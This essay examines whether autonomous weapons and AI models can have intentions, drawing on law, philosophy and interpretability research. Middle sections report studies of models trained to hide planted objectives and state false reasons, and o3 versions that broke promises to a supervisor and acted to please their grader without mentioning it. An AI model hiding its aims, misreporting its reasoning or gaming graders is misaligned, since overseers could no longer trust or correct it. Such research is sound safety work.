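The study used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted moves joined up into routes, and the agent sometimes appeared to replace a route that was blocked.

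The researchers then edited the activations to represent a longer route than the agent would normally choose. The agent took the longer route in 56 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they edited and whether the route was for the agent or a box. Similar edits in random directions worked in only 4 to 34 per cent. So the agent represented where the boxes would go, and these representations helped determine its moves. That is a kind of foresight, although only in a grid of 64 squares that the agent could see in full.

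Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result. Consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By giving it choices between goals and seeing which it pursues, an investigator can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular next state. The error is at most:

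`√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))`

Suppose a strike has a 0.95 probability of killing the bystander, and the agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps. The error is then at most about 0.046. An investigator could tell that the agent's choices reflected a high probability of death, but might not be able to distinguish 0.95 from 0.99, which could matter if the test is virtual certainty.

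The proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and that the rules never change, so it would not apply directly to a battlefield. Richens and colleagues also prove that an investigator can't recover a useful estimate from an agent that is competent only at achieving immediate results. A drone that fires at whatever its classifier marks as an enemy is closer to that case. Even if a model of the world can be reconstructed from an agent's choices, the agent may not have used such a model to make a given choice.

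### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model, completes a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes their results. The model's features for "rabbit" and "habit", meaning the patterns of activation that correspond to those concepts, were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

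Finding a representation of a future word in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, even though the model doesn't need to plan to produce them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require the representation both to cause the later word and to shape the words that lead up to it.

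In one test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it must already represent a later word such as "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an". Switching off features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them often fixed smaller models' mistakes. When writing rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

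Other studies differ on how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Jacopin tested small open models by replacing their entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on the Anthropic result, not a refutation.

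A court therefore could not assume that one model plans because a similar one does, and experts would have to test the weights of the system in question. All of these experiments also concern a model's own next few words, and predicting that a line will end in "rabbit" is very different from predicting that a missile will kill someone.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers test methods for finding a model's aims by planting an objective and seeing whether someone else can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors succeeded in a 2025 exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues went on to build a much larger test.

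Researchers trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use at most one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools.

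Reading activations sometimes helped. In one model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists the concepts active in the network. But for the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool intended to make the models more honest by altering their activations lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. A court should be at least as wary of a confession obtained this way as of one obtained by pressuring a human suspect. A prosecutor also could not rely on ten guesses about the system's aim, because the prosecution has to state what the aim was and prove it.

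### Reasons that a model writes down

A model can give fluent explanations that have nothing to do with how it decides, which makes its aims much harder to establish. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow known rules in making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to violate a safety policy under a given level of oversight. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to state a false rule confidently. All of them followed their actual rule in more than 95 per cent of validation cases.

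An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, they were at least as useful as any method of reading the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the best internal methods raised the agent's accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several well-known methods gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues deliberately trained in the false explanations, so their results don't show how often models omit their reasons in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues give some evidence from two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In tests where the models could try to please their grader (the process that scores their work), they wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least about 7 per cent of transcripts, they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning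 it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Models that researchers have modified for an experiment may also be poor guides to ordinary ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the original training had damaged the Pando models' ability to hold a conversation. When they retrained 80 of the models by another method, one tool for reading activations improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. Such tools might therefore work better on an undamaged commercial system. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually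 in normal training.

### Changing what a model believes

If a belief is part of the reason for an act, as Davidson thought, changing the belief should change the act. Højmark and colleagues used this idea to test whether a model was trying to do what its developers wanted or only what its grader would reward. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

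They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

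Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a programming task. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
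| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found the same pattern in a task about falsifying reports. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority. It was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader in three of four tests.

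This is better evidence of aim than a written explanation, because the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. The experiment cannot show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, but direct intent covers both. The evidence is still limited, because the trend comes from a single training run and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. The researchers also had to refine the method extensively, so failing to find an effect in another system would prove little. A defence lawyer could also argue that the retrained copies were no longer the system that had acted.

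### Proving foresight of a side effect

Suppose investigators find a prediction in the drone's activations that a bystander will die, and change it to a prediction that he will survive. If the drone no longer strikes, his death was apparently part of its reason for striking, which is evidence of direct intent.

If the drone still strikes, it may have predicted the death and been indifferent to it, in which case the death was a foreseen side effect. Or the probe may have found information in the network that the drone never used. Editing the prediction cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the prediction has no influence on the decision to strike.

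In a neural network, this may make oblique intent harder to establish than Ashton expected. Investigators would have to find something else that depended on the prediction, such as the casualty estimate the drone transmits, and show that it changes when they edit the prediction.

### What a weapon would have to record

These experiments are possible only if someone has kept the right evidence. A useful log would help investigators reconstruct what the drone could have done, what it predicted and what it was aiming at. At a minimum, it would need to contain:

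- the sensor data exactly as the software received it, along with anything the software had stored from earlier in the flight and any random numbers it used;
- the version of the weights that was running, including any changes during the flight;
- the actions available at each decision, including aborting, and the score the software gave each one;
- any explicit plans, predictions and probabilities, and any written reasoning;
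- the orders and settings that people entered, with times.

Investigators could recompute the drone's activations from the inputs and the weights, ideally on the same type of hardware, so the drone would not have to store them all. The developer would have to keep the training objective, the training data and the simulator. For a model-free drone, these might be the only way to find out which results had made an action valuable.

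The log also has to survive the attack. Many small attack drones carry their warhead into the target and are destroyed in the explosion. Such a drone would have to transmit its log before impact, when an enemy may be jamming its radio or its operators may want radio silence.

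## Whether meeting a definition amounts to having an intention

Suppose investigators recover the drone's complete log and rerun its software in a simulator, and all the evidence shows that the drone fired in order to kill the man with the pipe and would not have fired if he had already been dead. The drone then satisfies Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, but many philosophers would still deny that it intended anything.

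They might mean that the drone has no aims of its own, that it has no conscious experience, or that it is the wrong kind of thing to blame. These are separate claims. A cat stalking a bird has an aim and is probably conscious, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. A company has no consciousness beyond its employees', yet courts convict companies of crimes that require intent. So even if machines cannot deserve blame, they might still have aims, and they could have aims without being conscious.

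### Borrowed meanings

An intention is always about something, such as a man's death. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that the symbols in a computer program are about things only because people interpret them that way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the example of a thermometer that reads 22°C, which is about the temperature only for the people who design or use thermometers. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Philosophers call the thermometer's kind of meaning derived and the person's intrinsic.

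Searle's best-known argument is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back other shapes, which are sensible answers. He does not understand a word, and Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either.

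Suppose the rulebook contains the drone's software. The man receives long lists of numbers from a camera, does the arithmetic and passes out the results. One day the result is a 1, which makes the drone fire a missile at a farmer, although the man intended only to do the arithmetic.

The usual objection is that the man is just one component. No single brain cell intends anything either, so any intention to kill would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook, camera and missile. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

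Another objection is that the drone is connected to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. That is a problem for a language model trained only on text, but the drone's internal states depend on who is in front of its camera and help determine what happens to that person. Searle answered that a camera would only give the man more symbols to process. He thought that meaning and consciousness depend on physical powers of the brain that running a program does not reproduce.

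Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program is often to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat. He called this strategy the intentional stance and applied it to people and animals as well as machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat it as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is really like, and Keshet rejects it as evidence of agency for much the same reason. But Dennett held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way.

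Dennett also denied that human meanings are intrinsic. He imagined someone who wants to be frozen for centuries and builds a robot to protect the freezer. The builder cannot foresee every danger, so the robot has to make its own plans, but all its aims derive from the builder's. Dennett argued that natural selection produced people in much the same way, as machines for preserving their genes, so if the robot's aims are not real because they are derived, ours are not real either.

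This is a good reply to anyone who says a drone cannot have aims because its makers supplied them. It is less effective against Searle, who thought the important difference was in the brain, not in its history.

Dennett's view can also seem too generous, but it does not attribute intentions to everything that people see as having them. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a chase, a fight and an escape. If someone drew a wall across a triangle's path, the triangle would carry on through it, so treating it as having a goal would not help to predict its movement. Treating the drone as having a goal does help to predict what it will do in situations nobody has yet tried, such as flying around a wall placed in its way.

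### Aims in learners, animals and companies

Some accounts of agency set requirements that existing software can meet. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, developers supply the correct output for each example, whereas in reinforcement learning the system learns by trial and error which outputs lead to reward. Both kinds of system learn to respond differently to different inputs, but only reinforcement learning adjusts the system according to what its outputs achieve.

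By this standard, two drones could kill the same farmer, but only one might be an agent. It could have learned to hunt people in a simulator that rewarded it for hitting them. The other, which would not qualify, could combine an image classifier trained on labelled photographs with a handwritten rule to fire at anyone classified as a soldier. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, defining agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A drone that had learned a value for each action would fail this test unless it had also learned to predict consequences, as the Sokoban agent did.

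Intending may not take much sophistication, since animals seem to do it. Anscombe pointed out that we naturally explain a cat's crouching and slinking by saying that it is stalking a bird, although the cat cannot express any thoughts. The cat also cannot justify what it does or answer for the bird's death. So if the cat intends to catch the bird, intention does not require language or moral judgement. It might still require consciousness, which cats probably have.

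Companies have no consciousness of their own. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates, and attributed the managers' intent to the company. Gervais and Nay explain that courts sometimes also combine what several employees know. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it.

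Gervais and Nay conclude that the law has never required intent to be "original" in Searle's sense. They think courts could treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the machine, without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

But a company's intent comes from human minds, since the usual rules attribute an employee's state of mind to the company. The managers meant to pay the rebates, and everything the bank "knew" was known to somebody who worked there. Nobody at the company that built the drone, or in the army that used it, had decided to kill the man with the pipe, so there was no such state of mind to attribute.

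Christian List and Philip Pettit, who study group agency, have shown that a group's decisions can differ from those of its members. Suppose three officers must approve a strike, and their rules say to go ahead if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

| Officer | Is it a military target? | Are the expected civilian losses acceptable? | Is there no less harmful option? | Would approve the strike alone |
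|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rules require the strike, although every officer thinks it is wrong. So a group can be committed to something that none of its members supports. But the example only partly supports the case for machine intent, because each of the nine answers is a human judgement.

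### Intending without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that beliefs, desires and intentions do not require conscious experience. People believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything. A lecturer who needs to write on a whiteboard can want a marker without any sensation of wanting it, and drivers do not always notice when they use the brake. Semler concludes that a machine with no conscious experience could act intentionally.

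These examples all involve conscious people, though. Searle later argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could become conscious. The lecturer could notice that she wanted the marker, but a drone without experience could never notice anything. Semler's examples show that an intention need not involve a feeling at the time, but they don't show that something that never feels anything could have an intention.

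If an intention requires consciousness, most philosophers would probably say that current machines have none. Freire and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey about 3 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a separate survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

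The Model Penal Code's tests for purpose and recklessness use the words "conscious" and "consciously". Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and memory. The Code arguably requires only access consciousness. A contractor who knows that a man is asleep in a building, and takes this into account when planning its demolition, is no less guilty if the knowledge comes with no particular feeling. A drone might also meet this requirement if its prediction of a death was available to its planning software.

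### Owning an action

Keshet's main argument is about moral responsibility. It concerns transformers, the network design behind most language models, and has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, so far as responsibility is concerned.
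4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible for what they do.

Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed himself to the deception and can be asked to justify it, unlike someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure.

The title refers to how language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gave "fire" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, the same situation could lead to an attack on one run and not on the next. Keshet argues that randomness makes the system less predictable but does not make it the author of its actions.

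That seems right, but an operator can also set the software to always choose the most probable word, so the case against machine agency has to rest on the fourth step. Keshet supports this step partly by pointing out that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People are often inconsistent too. Keshet also holds that statistical patterns, not responsiveness to reasons, govern these systems. But in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, what a model believed about its grader had a large effect on whether it broke a promise. The model was responding to a reason to act, although not a moral one.

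Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns blame rather than intention. The cat also fails to meet Keshet's conditions for commitment, yet it still seems to intend to catch the bird.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada assumes that machines have aims but argues that they should not be blamed for pursuing them. Suppose a system receives a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident or because it does not know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It cannot learn to prefer grapes, because the reward determines whether learning has succeeded. Adding randomness would not change this, and a higher-level reward for choosing better rewards would be just as fixed. Sripada concludes that if the prespecified reward is for something bad, the system is not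 truly responsible for pursuing it.

A trained system's aims may differ from its reward, as the CoinRun agents' did, but the system did not choose those aims either. A larger problem is that the argument may also apply to people. Sripada considers it an open empirical question whether humans are reinforcement learners, and accepts that if they are, they are not truly responsible either. Criminal courts do not ask whether a murderer chose his own values, but they would have to if they adopted Sripada's standard, for people as well as machines.

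Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons, while The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots should be able to respond to blame.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon's killings would lack something morally important even if it made no mistakes. One of their two arguments is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce it to a list of rules, and that nobody can. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out both arguments step by step and objects to this one on the grounds that a system can learn from examples without such a list.

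Their second argument applies however well the machine performs. Even if a drone attacks exactly the people a good soldier would have attacked, it does not attack them for moral reasons, because it cannot recognise anything as a moral reason. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how it is permissible to fight, includes a requirement of right intention. Purves and colleagues apply this requirement to individual killings and conclude that there is always a serious moral reason against using such a weapon, although large enough benefits could outweigh it.

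They compare the weapon with two soldiers. One is a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons. The other is a racist who joined the army to kill members of a particular group but obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would not want an army to use either soldier, even if he behaved impeccably.

Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, replies that this confuses what makes a person good with what makes an act good. Wood thinks reasons matter in war only because they affect how people behave. The racist soldier is a bad risk because he may stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching or when it is unclear whether someone is a civilian. If his commander knew this would never happen, using him would still be somewhat distasteful, but it would be harder to say how he wronged an enemy soldier he lawfully shot. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems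 and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

The racist's case is about motive, which criminal law usually separates from intent. He and the soldier beside him both intend to kill the enemy, but for different reasons. A machine could likewise satisfy every definition of intent and still fail to act for the right reasons. Because it would lack the racist's hatred, the sociopath is the closer comparison.

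Philosophical Disquisitions gives a numerical example to show the harm the requirement might do. A human soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misjudges what he sees, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the machine would choose 15 fewer wrong targets. Purves and colleagues can accept the machine in this case, because they allow that benefits can outweigh their objection. The objection would then matter most when machines and soldiers performed about equally well.

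Purves and colleagues also accept a strange consequence about landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They agree that the new mine would protect civilians better, and that this has to be weighed against the objection.

Another possibility is that only the reasons of the people who deploy the weapon matter, just as we judge an artillery attack by the gunner's reasons. Purves and colleagues could answer that a commander who sends a drone into a valley has a reason for sending it, but not for killing the particular man it finds. The same is true of a gunner who shells a wood where enemy soldiers are hiding, yet few people think every such attack is wrong for that reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*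 considers whether an autonomous weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons, and denies that this would be grounds for preferring human troops.

Unlike the shell, the drone selects its target. If that selection is no more a decision than the path of a shell, the drone does not need reasons, and the comparison with the gunner is a good one. If it is a decision, the drone must have something like aims. So the argument works best against a machine that is enough of an agent to decide whom to kill but cannot recognise a moral reason for or against doing it. Semler doubts that every machine must be like that. Semler would say that a machine had acted for a moral reason, whether or not it was conscious, if it helped a stranger because it believed that doing so was right and wanted to do what was right. No such machine is known to exist.

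Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later based the objection on what enemy soldiers owe each other. In their view, soldiers on each side give up some of their protection against being killed and gain permission to kill in return. That permission depends on understanding the value of a human life, so a soldier cannot pass it on to a machine. This would explain why an enemy soldier might object to being killed by a drone even when a human could permissibly have shot him. It would not explain why killing the farmer was wrong, because he had never given up any of his protection.

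## Putting rules about intent into an autonomous weapon

Engineers can try to make a weapon obey rules about intent without settling whether it has intentions. The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, but they permit some attacks that will probably kill civilians as a side effect, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply this rule, a weapon's software would have to represent the difference between aiming at a death and merely expecting it, and some weapons' software may not represent deaths at all.

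### From a commander's purpose to a strike

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how people and machines divide the work of choosing a target. People fix the categories of target, the profile that stands for each category and how certain a match must be. The machine then finds particular people or objects that fit. The drone that killed the farmer might have gone through the following steps (the numbers are invented):

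| Step | What the software holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Military aim | Nothing: the aim of stopping enemy soldiers from crossing the valley is in the commander's orders | Why anyone should come under attack |
| Target category | A profile learned from pictures of men with rifles | The legal category, which excludes soldiers who have surrendered or are helpless from their wounds |
| Area and time limits | A set of coordinates and the hours from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. | The commander's reasons for expecting no civilians there |
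| Recognition score | 0.91 for a shape in the camera image | Who the man is, what he is doing and why |
| Threshold | A yes, because 0.91 is above 0.85 | The remaining doubt and the cost of a mistake |
| Strike | A position to steer towards | The fact that someone there will die |

The score of 0.91 does not mean the man has a 91 per cent chance of being a soldier. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of soldiers and 2 per cent of farmers. In a valley with 10 soldiers and 500 farmers, it would flag about 9 soldiers and 10 farmers.

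This drone has a category and a score, but it does not represent the farmer's death as an end, a means or a side effect. The depot drone is more sophisticated because it predicts the results of a strike and assigns values to them.

How much the profile leaves out depends on the target. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. It recognises them by comparing their signals with a library of known air-defence systems. The signal is what makes the object a hostile radar, so the profile is close to the legal category. Sari contrasts this with an imagined weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns what its targets look like. If an army sent this weapon to search for several kinds of military vehicle, it would rely on visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. A long object in a man's hands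 is an even less reliable sign that he is a soldier.

In ordinary NATO targeting, someone has to confirm just before an attack that the person or object in front of them is the approved target. With these autonomous weapons, a match serves as both validation and approval. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that before switching the weapon on, commanders must therefore assess every strike it might make. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found one. On this view, weighing civilian harm against military advantage must also wait until then. If Sari is right, some of the checks the law requires must happen when only the software can do them, and a recognition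 score is not enough for those checks.

### Putting a price on deaths

The simplest addition is a penalty for killing people. In the original depot example, striking was worth 9 before any penalty and had a 0.95 probability of killing a bystander. A penalty of 5 for his death left striking worth 4.25, so the drone struck. With a penalty of 20, striking is worth `9 − 0.95 × 20 = −10`, so the drone aborts.

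The penalty changes what the drone does but doesn't determine what it intends. With a penalty of 5, the drone strikes, and the death is still a side effect. With a penalty of 20, it aborts in order to keep him alive, because it would strike if something else guaranteed his survival.

Suppose the guard in the other version of the example is a civilian nightwatchman. Killing him and then striking was worth 8, so with a penalty of 5 it is worth 3, still better than aborting. The same penalty therefore allows the drone to kill the bystander as a side effect and the watchman as a means. With a penalty of 9, the drone would happen to strike despite the bystander but spare the watchman. But if the depot were worth 20 instead of 10, the drone would kill either man, and a valuable enough target would outweigh any other fixed penalty in the same way.

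### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a separate component to check each strike before a weapon carries it out. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It has four steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
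2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when to fire. A single violation blocks the strike.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, it blocks the strike even if nothing forbids it.
4. It searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least estimated harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5, it blocks the strike.

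Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulations. In one, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. (American forces had declined to bomb a similar gathering of Taliban fighters in 2006.) In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

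These simulations show that the rules can work when the information is correct. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually recognise targets accurately enough. If a classifier labelled the farmer a soldier with high confidence, the governor would not block the strike.

The last step comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to avoid aiming at civilians and to try to reduce the harm to them. The governor's search reduces the harm but does not check what the weapon is aiming at. The people in the taxi appear only in an estimate of casualties. That estimate could be the same if the plan were to kill them so that their taxi would block the road and trap the convoy.

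*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, that may reveal more about human intent than the governor does. Before a mission, it shows the operator each obligation to use force and any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator must acknowledge each one and then type their name to accept responsibility.

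The operator can also override the governor, according to a simple rule:

`weapon may fire = governor permits XOR operator overrides`

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so an override reverses the governor's decision. One operator can stop a permitted strike immediately. To release a blocked strike, the program must first show the operator every prohibition that the strike would violate. Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must then approve it. The system logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser not to let people override a blocked strike.

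Suppose two officers release a strike after reading that a hospital is within the blast radius. The log would be strong evidence that they knew what they were risking, and perhaps that they were practically certain of the harm. But if the governor wrongly approves a strike on a farmer, nobody overrides it, and the log contains only a name that someone typed before the mission, when no one knew the farmer would be there.

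In 2009 the responsibility advisor was only partly built, and an experimenter tested its feasibility by playing an inexperienced user in two scenarios. When Hyman, a science writer, asked whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin replied that "you never really know".

### Automating double effect

The doctrine of double effect depends on the distinction that the governor lacks. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turned the doctrine into conditions for a program to check, using a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

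| Condition | How the program checks it |
|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden | It looks for a duty not to perform the action |
| The good sufficiently outweighs the bad | It adds the utility of every effect the action starts, subtracts the utility of every effect it ends, and requires the total to exceed a chosen number, γ |
| The agent intends only good effects | It must be able to prove that the agent intends at least one good effect |
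| The agent does not intend any bad effect | It must be unable to prove that the agent intends one |
| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | It deletes the people and things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still happens |
| The agent would rather not be in this situation | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this out because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning |

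They demonstrated the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a man in front of it, which will kill him.

Each death had a utility of −1 and γ was 0.5, so exchanging two deaths for one was a large enough benefit in both cases. The program approved switching the trolley but rejected pushing a man in front of it, because only the push failed the test for means. Switching would still save the two people if the man on the side track were absent, but nothing would stop the trolley if there were no man to push. Each case took fewer than 40 formulas to describe, and the checks took a few seconds.

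This goes further than a penalty, because the program reached different verdicts on two actions with the same number of deaths. But the researchers supplied the intention rather than discovering it in an independent system. They told the program that the agent ought to save the two people, and in their logic an agent intends to do what it knows it ought to do.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method needs access to a system's intentions. They say it could not verify a "black box" that reveals only its inputs and outputs, and that asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. They also argue that knowing a system's utility function is no substitute for knowing its intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same utility function, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog, but only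 the car that doesn't like killing dogs complies with the doctrine.

This example works only if "utility" means the designers' measure of good and bad results. If it meant what each car was pursuing, the two functions would differ. The example therefore counts against assuming that a car with a good objective must have good intentions, but not against Ward and colleagues' definition, which infers intent from an agent's own utility, beliefs and alternatives.

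Another difficulty in applying the program to a weapon is that its condition about bad intentions is met whenever the program cannot prove that there is one. A drone whose records contain an intention to destroy a depot, but nothing about people, would pass. A weapon's designers could therefore satisfy this condition by recording less.

The test for means also goes wrong in the case of the nightwatchman. Suppose the program treats shooting him and striking the depot as separate actions. If the program deletes everything about the watchman, nobody is there to stop the attack, and the strike still destroys the depot. The test would therefore classify his death as a side effect, although the drone shot him in order to reach the depot. The test works for the man in front of the trolley because the plan uses his body, but it fails when people are killed for being in the way, which is a common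 reason for soldiers to kill.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch another definition for planning software, under which an effect is a means if a later step in the plan requires it. This definition handles the watchman case better, because if the plan is to shoot him, fly in and strike, and flying in requires him to be dead, then his death is a means.

Someone also has to decide which deaths the program counts as bad. The doctrine forbids intending any bad effect, so a program that counted enemy soldiers' deaths as bad would reject most ordinary combat. If it does not count them, the drone could intend the death of a farmer whom the classifier has mislabelled as a soldier and still comply.

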